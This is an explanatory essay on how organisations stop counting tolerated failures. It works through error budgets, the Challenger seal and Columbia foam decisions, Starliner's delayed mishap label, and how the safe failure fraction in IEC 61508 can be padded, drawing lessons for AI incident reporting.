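# Keeping tolerated failures visible in AI risk accounting and incident reporting

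## How an accepted failure drops out of the count

Risk accounting means recording what goes wrong in a system, and how often, so that the people responsible can judge whether it is safe enough to keep running. Incident reporting is the part of risk accounting in which they report these problems to someone else, such as a regulator or the public. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long done both, and in the past few years lawmakers have begun to require them of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

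Every organisation that runs a risky system accepts some failures, because preventing all of them would cost too much or require switching the system off. If people stop recording an accepted failure as a failure, nobody will have the figures to show whether it has become more frequent or more severe, or has coincided with a second fault.

### The basic terms

A failure is an event in which a system does not do what its makers or operators meant it to do, whether or not anyone comes to harm. A gas boiler fails, for example, when its flame goes out and the water runs cold. Harm is injury, loss or damage. If the boiler leaks carbon monoxide and a tenant falls ill, the failure has caused harm. If an alarm wakes the tenant, who gets out unhurt, the leak is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

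The landlord relies on a yearly inspection and the alarm as safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains with both in place. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), a vocabulary identical to the international standard ISO 31073, adds in a note that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. Risk acceptance is a decision by a named person or body to let a residual risk stand, as when the landlord decides that the old boiler can last another winter. A risk threshold is a level that someone sets in advance, above which a risk triggers action. The alarm sounds when carbon monoxide reaches a certain level and stays silent below it, even with some gas in the room.

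Suppose the flame goes out about once a month, and the tenant, who has learned to relight it, no longer rings the landlord. This is a tolerated failure, one that people know about and have decided, openly or by habit, to live with. Tolerating it may be sensible, but if the flame starts going out every week, the landlord's file will still hold only the one complaint from the autumn. The cause could be a blocked flue, which can also fill the flat with carbon monoxide.

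### Why every operator accepts some failure

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, accepts that some risk of harm is unavoidable. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. As a guideline, HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable if the chance of death is below one in a million a year. It sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at one in 1,000 a year for workers, and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE calls the risks between these levels "tolerable" rather than acceptable, meaning that society is willing to live with them in return for some benefit and trusts that someone is controlling them properly.

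Household electricity shows why the middle and lower bands exist. HSE estimates that it carries a risk of death of about one in a million a year. But it also lights homes and runs life-support machines, so a country that gave up electricity to avoid this risk would lose more lives than it saved.

Engineers of online services reach a similar conclusion by considering cost. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an excerpt from Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping such services running), calls 100% the wrong reliability target "for basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the handbook, explains that one further step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before, and that users may not notice it. Someone on a phone that works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that works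 99.99% of the time from one that works 99.999%. In the chapter's example, raising the reliability of a service with $1 million in revenue from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so a team should accept the failures if preventing them would cost more. Perfect reliability would also rule out improving the service, because software changes are a major source of outages.

So acceptance is unavoidable and often the right decision, but an operator that accepts a failure still has to count it, and that duty is easy to neglect. The ISO vocabulary defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision" and notes that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. HSE wants operators to keep monitoring their controls even where further spending would be grossly disproportionate, in case the risk changes. HSE developed its framework from guidance on nuclear power stations, which ONR, Britain's nuclear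 regulator, publishes online. That guidance describes a tolerated risk as one "we need to keep under review" and never ignore.

### A threshold that becomes a permission: the error budget

The error budget is the simplest worked example of acceptance by number. A team first sets a service level objective, or SLO: the share of time, or of requests, for which the service should work. The error budget is what the objective leaves over:

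error budget = (1 − SLO) × exposure

Exposure is the amount of use against which people count failures. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a service-level objective (SLO) of 99.9% availability allows 0.001 × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes of outage. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, counts requests instead of minutes, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

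The rules for using the 43.2 minutes turn them from a limit into an allowance. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) compares them to a household budget that it is "OK to spend". A team at Google may keep releasing new versions while any of the budget remains. When it runs out, Thurgood's policy halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes. Google describes the target as "both a minimum and a maximum", reasoning that a team that far exceeds it has given up features it could have built. The table of downtimes in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) is headed "Allowed unavailability window". Google has even planned an outage of Chubby, an internal service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes how users had come to rely on it too heavily.

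The allowance also affects which failures teams investigate. Under Thurgood's policy, a team must write a postmortem, an inquiry into causes, when a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. At 99.9% that budget is 40.3 minutes, and 20% of it is just over eight minutes. Five outages of eight minutes each would therefore fit inside the budget without requiring a postmortem. A second clause might cover them. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, about 26 minutes, the team must put a top-priority repair into its next quarterly plan. Five eight-minute outages with a common cause would exceed that limit, but the team will only know they belong to one class if someone has recorded the cause of each.

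The budget keeps failures fairly visible because it includes a running total, which the landlord doesn't have. Hilton and colleagues also advise teams to trace the failures counted against the budget to their causes each day, and they treat a steady stream of small errors as a sign of a fundamental fault in the software. A team that follows this advice loses very little information about its failures. If a team checks only whether the month ended within budget, it still has the total but doesn't learn what caused the failures.

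The total includes only what the team chose to measure. A chart in Google's *Implementing SLOs* plots the number of customer support complaints each day against the budget lost that day. On one day, users made 40 complaints and the service lost no budget. Google treats such a mismatch as normal and as a reason to revise the measure.

Teams can also change the target. The same chapter's table of recommended responses advises loosening the SLO when a service misses its target but customers remain satisfied. Hilton and colleagues discuss a service that has an error budget of 43 minutes a month and keeps using 50 to 60. If the overrun barely affects revenue, they think the team may reasonably lower the target to 99.5%, which by the same arithmetic permits 216 minutes. They warn against using "users don't really care" as a reason to enlarge the budget by half each period. Three such increases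 would raise it from 43.2 minutes to almost 146, and every month could still end within the limits of the policy then in force. As a safeguard, they recommend writing down the data and reasoning behind each target. Google's chapter also calls for recording who approved the target and when it will next be reviewed.

### Four routes out of the count

Failures leave the record in four main ways, and one failure may take several of them in turn.

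People may reclassify an unchanged failure as normal when the standard they judge it by drops. A tenant who reported a boiler fault in October regards it by January as the way the boiler works, and an outage that broke a 99.9% uptime target is within specification once the target is lowered to 99.5%.

People who count failures may exempt one because they already know about it. Google once counted scheduled maintenance outages of the website where advertisers manage their campaigns as planned downtime, which kept them out of the unplanned downtime figure. That was reasonable for a tool that people used mostly during office hours, but such an exemption also excludes every later occurrence, including any that lasts longer than expected.

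An accepted failure may not show up in a good overall rate. HSE put the yearly risk of death from gas at one in 1,510,000, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain, but tenants whose landlords skipped the safety checks faced a greater risk. Severity can be lost in the same way. Google points out that a constant low rate of errors and an occasional complete outage may produce the same total.

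Finally, a definition of an incident that requires harm may leave out an accepted failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that most policy definitions of an AI incident, the event that a scheme or law requires someone to record or report, cover only events that have caused harm. Under such a definition, the night the alarm woke the tenant would not be counted.

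Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although established high-risk industries collect theirs routinely. They list as unsettled whether repeated occurrences of the same failure count as one incident or many. If they count as one, a known fault can recur more often without raising the number of incidents.

### Normalization of deviance and drift

Reclassification has the largest literature. In her study of the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan named it the normalization of deviance, in which repeated departures from a standard come to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that the people involved are competent and sincerely believe the system is safe, unlike managers who knowingly break a safety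 rule after weighing the consequences. They draw four mechanisms from earlier research: pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution, people take past success as evidence of safety, the division of labour keeps warnings from those with the power to act, and outside overseers grow close to the organisations they oversee. The paper argues, by analogy with three well-documented disasters, that all four now operate in AI companies. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy can show how such a process works but not how often it ends badly.

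While Vaughan describes a change in what organisations regard as normal, Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a related change in what they do. He pictures work as bounded on three sides, by bankruptcy, by more work than staff can bear, and by unsafe operation. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers push away from overload. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, and these two pressures favour the cheaper and easier ones, so work migrates toward the safety boundary without anyone having chosen that direction. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this movement. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but deciding whether a particular organisation is drifting still requires evidence about that organisation.

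Safeguards can hide the movement. Rasmussen observes that because a well-designed system has several layers of defence, breaching one has no immediate visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts taken in other departments, which that person cannot see. He doubts that wider margins alone will help, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they maintain the counter-pressure. He considers it most promising to identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to those who work near it.

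In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker calls the same movement drift into failure and explains why the people involved see so little of it. Each step is small, and each one that ends well becomes the baseline for the next. An organisation can also immediately measure the time or money that a relaxed rule saves, while the safety it has given up is hard to quantify, and a run of good results may be due more to luck than to the decision to relax the rule.

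Dekker doubts that better reporting can fix this problem, because once a departure from the standard is routine, nobody thinks it worth reporting, even where staff can report without fear. He argues that accidents in very safe industries grow out of normal work rather than incidents, so incident reports are of doubtful value for further safety improvements. This argument is strong against schemes that rely on a person noticing something odd, but weaker against automatic counts. A server logs a failed request whether or not any engineer finds it remarkable, and this year's failures can still be compared with the first year's as long as someone has kept the original target next to the current one.

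## Space Shuttle seals and foam: damage redefined as acceptable

The designers of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets did not expect hot gas to touch the rubber seals in the joints. But for four years NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol accepted seals that gas had scorched and partly eroded. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked, and the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the records on the seals from the first tests to the last flight.

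### How scorched seals became normal

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint, with putty in front of them as insulation. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly, which loosened the rings' grip. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

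NASA rates parts by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that a complete failure could destroy the vehicle but that a backup existed. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would still seal once pressure had passed about 40% of its maximum. After further tests, Marshall withdrew the claim of a backup, and in December 1982 it changed the rating to Criticality 1. Shuttle rules required a backup, so the programme now needed a waiver (a signed exemption) to keep flying. A senior official at headquarters signed one in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

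Managers continued to believe that the second ring provided a backup. Several told the Commission that it would work unless the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly, but neither the rating nor the waiver includes that qualification. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

Inspectors had already found damage after the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. Gas had eroded a first ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion they ever found on a first ring in a joint between segments. Marshall did not give the problem a number in its tracking system, and nobody reported it at the headquarters readiness review for the next flight.

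Erosion affected two joints in February 1984, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and a ring missing 95 thousandths had still held in a laboratory test. Based on these figures, which left a margin of about 5%, Marshall recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". Headquarters approved the next flight knowing that the erosion might recur. The permitted erosion had risen from zero to 90 thousandths of an inch, although the joint had not changed.

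The Commission traced much of the damage to a safety check. Technicians pumped air into each joint before launch to test whether the rings sealed. The air blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas later reached the rubber through them. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between segments. After technicians raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights did. Witnesses from both organisations said they had known about the link. They kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

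In January 1985 a Shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments and heated the second ring in one of them. Thiokol concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page briefing at Marshall included a warning that cold had made the leak more likely. Staff cut the briefing down for headquarters to a one-page chart that left out temperature and gave "redundancy" as a reason for accepting the risk. NASA had formally recorded two years earlier that the joint had no reliable backup.

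The flight of April 1985 came closer to disaster. In a nozzle joint, the first ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring eroded by 0.032 inches but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until someone fixed the problem or showed that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for every flight that followed, including the six before *Challenger*'s last. He told the Commission that the constraint required him to check before every launch that the damage was still "within our experience base". NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management, but the Commission found no mention of this one or its waivers in any readiness review briefing.

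In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, gave 17 reasons for closing the seal problem, although he belonged to a task force still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error because he had rejected the request. But because the system showed no open problem, nobody raised the constraint at *Challenger*'s readiness review, and the Shuttle flew without even a waiver on file.

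The Commission blamed both a rule of the tracking system and the people who used it. NASA continued to track only anomalies that were "outside the data base" of earlier flights. Each damaged seal therefore made the next one less likely to be tracked, so the record became sparser as the damage became more common.

### Feynman and the "safety factor of three"

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, used his own appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, to attack officials' argument for flying after the cold launch of January 1985. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because gas had eroded a ring only one third of the way through its radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep.

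Feynman compared the ring to a bridge. An engineer may build a bridge to hold three times the expected load, so that it survives an overloaded lorry or a flaw in the steel. If the expected load then cracks a beam one third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. In Feynman's view, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because the beam was not meant to crack, just as the rings were not meant to erode.

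A ratio of three would still have been informative if anyone had known the maximum erosion the gas could cause. Thiokol had a formula for this, but it came from a curve fitted to scattered data. Some measurements were twice the value on the curve, so Feynman thought the scatter alone made erosion of twice the prediction quite possible. The April 1985 ring did lose nearly twice the supposed maximum, though the cause was the first ring's failure to seal, which the calculation had assumed would not happen.

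Mulloy gave the Commission a better figure. Later hot-gas tests had shown that a ring could lose 125 thousandths of an inch and still seal, about two and a half times the worst erosion found in a joint between segments. This margin is wider but has the same weakness, because it is based on comparing the ring's strength with the damage that had happened to occur so far.

Feynman found similar reasoning about the Shuttle's main engines, which played no part in the accident. Blades in a fuel pump's turbine were cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counted a crack as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken through, and Feynman wrote that "with this definition no engine has yet failed". Inspectors would look for cracks between flights and replace the blades, so cracking became a maintenance problem. He allowed that this might be sound.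 Three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades without one breaking, but he asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow too slowly to break a blade in flight.

### The flights left off the plot

On the evening before the launch, with 31°F (−1°C) forecast for the morning, engineers and managers at Thiokol and NASA spent three hours on the telephone discussing the cold. Thiokol had physical evidence that cold affected the seals. Its engineers had squeezed a rubber ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as a joint does at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

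The flight record seemed to contradict this. The participants had a plot of the number of incidents against joint temperature for the seven flights on which heat had damaged rings in the joints between segments. The points formed a rough U, with three incidents at 53°F and two at 75°F, and the group concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out every flight without damage because they believed those flights held no relevant information. Cherry's teaching sheet *Challenger*, which prints the plot with and without the missing flights, suggests that even the incomplete plot might have led its readers to the right answer if there had been one incident at 75°F instead of two.

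When the Commission included the flights without recorded damage, it counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (Inspectors could check only 19 of those twenty, because one flight's boosters were lost at sea.) Without the undamaged flights as a measure of exposure, the plot could show how bad the damage was, but not how often it occurred at each temperature.

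Statisticians later worked out how strong the pattern was. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* fitted an equation to the 23 flights with inspected boosters. At the higher test pressure it reduces to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

where p is the probability that gas erodes the first ring in any one joint between segments, and t is the joint's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The equation gives about 0.01 at 75°F, 0.33 at 53°F and 0.95 at 31°F. Once it took temperature into account, the analysis found no statistically significant effect of the test pressure, which sits awkwardly with the Commission's emphasis on holes in the putty.

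Erosion alone did not destroy a Shuttle, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), extended the calculation to the failure of a whole joint. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophe was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. These figures are rough. No Shuttle had flown within 22 degrees of the forecast, and the National Academies' 90% interval for the probability of erosion at 31°F runs from about 0.5 to 1. But even the bottom of that interval implies three damaged joints out of six, and NASA had the data for the calculation in its files on the night of the call.

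### Foam strikes become a maintenance matter

NASA redesigned the booster joint after the accident. Meanwhile, foam insulation kept falling off the Shuttle's external fuel tank, as it had since the first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes the original specification, which prohibited any debris from the tank's critical zone except from normal wear caused by heat. NASA had good reason for the rule, since a thumbnail could mark parts of the heat shield. After debris damaged the shield on the first flight, technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Over the whole programme, the Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents per flight.

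At first NASA opened a formal entry, called an In-Flight Anomaly, each time it knew the tank had lost a large piece of foam. Before the next launch, someone had to resolve the anomaly or prove that it did not threaten the crew. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off a ramp beside the bipod, a fitting that joined the tank to the Shuttle. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the closure papers contained no plan to stop the foam coming off. By 1990 staff were calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. After two flights in 1993, they closed anomalies partly on the grounds that the debris was "in-family".

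NASA defined an in-family problem as one that staff had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood", and managers could approve performance outside the limits as in-family if it had happened before. It defined an accepted risk as a known and understood threat whose causes were unlikely to recur. Foam loss fitted neither definition well, because it happened on most flights and engineers remained unsure why. NASA offices also used conflicting labels. In 1992, after the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history, one office closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that the same foam was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Calling the foam an accepted risk meant admitting that it was dangerous, and ten years later managers were still arguing over which label applied.

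In October 2002 a chunk of foam 12 inches long broke off the bipod ramp and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the event as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have needed an answer before the next launch. For the first time after a major debris event, the programme's managers refused. They instead assigned the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause. The deadline for the action slipped past two launches, the second of which was *Columbia*'s on 16 January 2003. Programme rules did not require that flight's readiness review to discuss actions, and the review's documents do not mention the October strike. Foam from the same ramp hit *Columbia*'s left wing on the way up. The Shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven aboard.

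After the October strike, NASA's safety office told managers there was a 99% chance that the ramps would not shed foam on the next flight. It based this estimate on 61 recent flights, a period that left out three earlier losses NASA knew about. The office also counted flights without usable photographs as flights without foam loss, whereas the engineers in 1986 had left undamaged flights out of their analysis. When the Board had NASA search all its images, NASA found two losses that nobody had noticed. Including *Columbia*'s last flight, the left ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about one in ten.

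Tolerance of foam also affected what managers did while *Columbia* was in orbit. In 1988, when debris struck *Atlantis*, Mission Control had the crew inspect the heat shield with a camera, and *Atlantis* landed with a tile missing and 707 dents. Fourteen years later, managers who knew of the strike on *Columbia* declined to ask for pictures of the wing.

### Starliner: a serious mishap declared late

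In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed test. It lost manoeuvrability on the approach and recovered before docking. NASA later brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts, who had expected to spend at most two weeks in space, returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. NASA did not declare a mishap at the time.

On 19 February 2026 NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious class, citing the loss of manoeuvrability and the financial damage. According to the television station KQ2, a mishap is Type A if it involves more than $2 million of damage, the loss of a vehicle or of control over it, or a death. *Challenger* and *Columbia* were also Type A mishaps, KQ2 notes. Starliner had met the loss-of-control criterion before it docked. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident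 a type A mishap* (2026) adds that the costs were more than a hundred times the financial threshold, and that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, blamed the delay in classifying the flight on concern for the programme's reputation. In a letter that The Space Review quotes, he wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

Had NASA applied the label, responsibility for the investigation would have moved to its safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel found that, without it, it remained unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who had authority to decide. The panel wants NASA to make the criteria for applying the label "unambiguous". NASA had used its categories more readily after Starliner's first uncrewed test in 2019, which it designated a "high visibility close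 call", its term for a serious near miss.

The causes the investigators described resemble those in the Shuttle cases. According to Astronomy, NASA had accepted thruster faults on earlier Starliner flights as an "unexplained anomaly". Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that the investigators found the leadership "overly risk-tolerant" and Isaacman spoke of schedule pressure and "decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts. In February 2026, engineers still did not know the root cause of the thruster failures.

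### Rule-following, pressure and hindsight

Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) remains the fullest attempt to explain how capable people came to accept the seals. She first suspected misconduct and looked for broken rules, because her definition of misconduct required them, as she explains in a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that the engineers and managers had largely followed the rules. For instance, they had used waivers, an official procedure with forms and signatures, as NASA intended.

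Vaughan describes how, for years, the booster engineers repeatedly found damage, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, formally accepted the risk and flew again. Each time, they completed the proper paperwork and widened the range of damage they would treat as normal the next time. She argues that production pressure played a large part, but that people had absorbed it into their idea of good engineering and so did not feel they were choosing between safety and the schedule.

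Others put more weight on managers who knew better. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the 1983 waiver was approved so that the next Shuttle could fly, but the official who signed it denied this. Nobody invited a safety representative to the call the day before the launch. The Columbia board thought that a deadline for building the space station had probably influenced the October 2002 decision.

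The Commission's evidence supports Vaughan on the criticality waiver, which carried the required signatures. It supports her less on the launch constraint, which Marshall did not report upwards even though a written rule required it to. The loss of *Columbia* strengthens her case, because a few reckless managers at Marshall in 1985 cannot explain it. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, with a different contractor and part, NASA again moved a known fault step by step into milder categories, mostly through its own procedures.

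A harder objection is that people call a decision "deviance" once it has ended badly. Every Shuttle flew with a long list of known faults, and most of those faults never killed anyone. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Vaughan herself argued that the warnings looked mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them. The Columbia board, writing "in retrospect", called the foam strike of October 2002 a "strong signal".

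The objection is persuasive against the claim that managers should have foreseen the accidents, but less so against the claim that they lost track of their own standard, which they could have checked at any time. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, NASA's files held the original expectation of no erosion, the later limit of 90 thousandths of an inch and the measurement of 171. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, concluded in a July 1985 memorandum that the company had "mistakenly accepted" that it could fly without fear of failure while it looked for a solution. He wrote that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had, the result could be "loss of human life".

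## Functional safety standards: how failures are sorted and counted

NASA's managers labelled scorched seals and lost foam after they occurred, and the labels became milder over the years. Makers of safety equipment for refineries, oil platforms and cars classify failures before a device is installed. They list the ways it could fail and assign each to a category defined by an international standard. This makes it harder to move a known failure into a milder category later. But the device's safety rating also depends on these categories, so makers have a reason to choose favourable ones.

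### Safe or dangerous, detected or undetected

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting when something goes wrong. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) limits the term to active systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable technology, so a wall that contains a spill does not qualify. On a tank of pressurized gas, for example, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts off the inflow if the pressure gets too high. Together they perform one safety function. The valve rarely has to close, so a day of normal running gives little evidence that it would close when needed.

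The general standard for such equipment is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Process plants such as refineries use their own version, IEC 61511, and carmakers use ISO 26262. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For a function that is rarely needed, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not work when called on. The range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 at SIL 2, and 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 at SIL 3.

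A failure is safe if it shuts off the tank's inflow unnecessarily or makes an unnecessary shutoff more likely. It is dangerous if it could leave the valve open while the pressure rises. Engineers then divide dangerous failures by whether the equipment reveals them. If the sensor's signal drops out and the controller raises an alarm, the failure is detected. If the valve rusts open and nothing indicates the fault, the failure is undetected, and it lasts until someone tests the valve or high pressure requires it to close.

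The same failure can be safe or dangerous, depending on how the equipment is used. *IEC 61508 Product Approvals*, which Summers wrote before the 2010 revision, gives the example of a burnt-out coil in an electrically operated valve. The failure is safe if the safety function works by cutting the power, but dangerous if it works by switching the power on. A manufacturer who sells the valve for both uses cannot classify the failure without knowing how the buyer will use the valve.

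### The safe failure fraction

A low calculated probability of failure is not enough to earn a high SIL. IEC 61508 also limits the level a design may claim according to how much backup it has and what share of its failures are safe or detected. Lundteigen calls such limits "brake pads": a maker who assumes flattering failure rates will calculate a low probability and may then build too simple a system. The share is the safe failure fraction, or SFF:

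SFF = (safe + dangerous detected) / (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

Suppose that in a billion hours of use a valve assembly would have 100 safe failures, 300 dangerous detected ones and 100 dangerous undetected ones. Its SFF is 400/500, or 80%. For a simple device with well-known ways of failing, used without a backup, the standard allows SIL 1 if the SFF is below 60%, SIL 2 from 60%, and SIL 3 from 90%. This assembly may therefore claim SIL 2. (The limits are stricter for complex devices, such as controllers that run software.)

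An analyst now lists another 500 failures that make no difference to the safety function, such as drift in a resistor whose exact value doesn't matter. If the analyst counts them as safe, the SFF rises to 900/1,000, or 90%, and the assembly may qualify for SIL 3 even though no part has changed.

The average probability of failure on demand does not move. A hidden failure can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval:

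average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected rate × test interval / 2

With 100 undetected failures per billion hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this is 0.0000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 in 10,000. The formula does not include the 500 extra failures.

Strangely, the SFF would also rise to 90% if the assembly had 500 more dangerous failures and its self-tests caught them all.

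| | Original assembly | 500 "no effect" failures counted as safe | 500 more dangerous failures, all detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe failure fraction | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Highest level without a backup | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| Dangerous undetected failures per billion hours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average probability of failure on demand, ignoring repair time | 4.4 in 10,000 | 4.4 in 10,000 | 4.4 in 10,000 |

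The blog post *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the same oddity with bigger numbers. A well-made item with 50 dangerous failures per billion hours is reliable enough for SIL 3 but still needs self-tests or a backup to satisfy the SFF rule. A cheap item with 5,000 qualifies if its self-tests catch 99% of them. Both have 50 undetected failures per billion hours, but the cheap item also has 4,950 detected failures that someone has to deal with.

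Summers found that manufacturers commonly padded the SFF with harmless failures in the product manuals she reviewed. One manufacturer of a globe valve reported more "no effect" failures (0.0094 a year) than real ones (0.0082). Including them raised the SFF from 59.2%, just short of the 60% required for SIL 2, to 80.9%. In a report on a device that monitors whether a machine has stopped, Pepperl+Fuchs counts "don't care" failures as safe, citing IEC 61508. But it advises users to leave them out when estimating how often the device will trip needlessly.

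A plant needs three valves in series to reach SIL 3 if their SFF is below 60%, but only two if it is above, according to an article in the refinery trade magazine PTQ (*Q2 2024 Issue*, 2024). The higher SFF can therefore save a manufacturer from supplying an extra valve. The article reports that designers and manufacturers have "always tried to prove" that the figure is above 60%.

### The 2010 exclusion

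The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 changed the definition of a safe failure. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* explains that a failure now counts as safe only if it makes the system trip, meaning go to a safe state, or makes a trip more likely. The edition also named two kinds of failure that are neither safe nor dangerous. A "no effect" failure happens in a part that helps carry out the safety function but does not directly affect it. A "no part" failure happens in a component with no role in the function. Lundteigen confirms that analysts must leave both kinds out of the SFF.

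According to Analog Devices' *50% Safe*, the committee added the "no effect" class to stop makers from using such failures to improve the safe failure fraction (SFF). In the paper's worked example, half of a chip's failures have no effect and the rest split evenly between safe and dangerous. With no self-tests, the SFF is 75% under the 1998 rules and 50% under the 2010 rules. Summers had argued that even the first edition never allowed makers to count no-effect failures as safe, because it defined a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function, so a device that still worked had not failed.

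An analysis that R. STAHL published for one of its switching repeaters, which pass on the state of a switch, follows the newer rule. It lists 83 "no effect" failures per billion hours separately and leaves them out of the total of 156. The SFF is 80%, but counting the 83 as safe would have raised it to 87%. Because the 83 failures are still listed, an engineer who disagrees with the label can recalculate the SFF.

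The rule still leaves room for judgement. When a self-test breaks, the valve still works, but nobody will learn of its next fault. *Safe vs Dangerous* classes the broken self-test as "no effect", though it acknowledges that this can make a dangerous failure more likely. Summers had found manufacturers counting such breakdowns as safe. *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance*, by the certification company exida, says the 2010 definitions "lack clarity" and proposes a separate category, annunciation failures.

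### Critics of the fraction and their answer

Summers argues more broadly that the SFF cannot work as a check on makers' failure rates. The committee introduced it because those rates might be too optimistic, but makers calculate it from the same rates. She saw no correlation between a product's SFF and its safety. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, reached a similar conclusion using examples from the offshore oil and gas industry. They accepted that rules on backup may be needed to compensate for design mistakes, which failure rates capture poorly, but considered the SFF "an unnecessary concept" for setting those rules.

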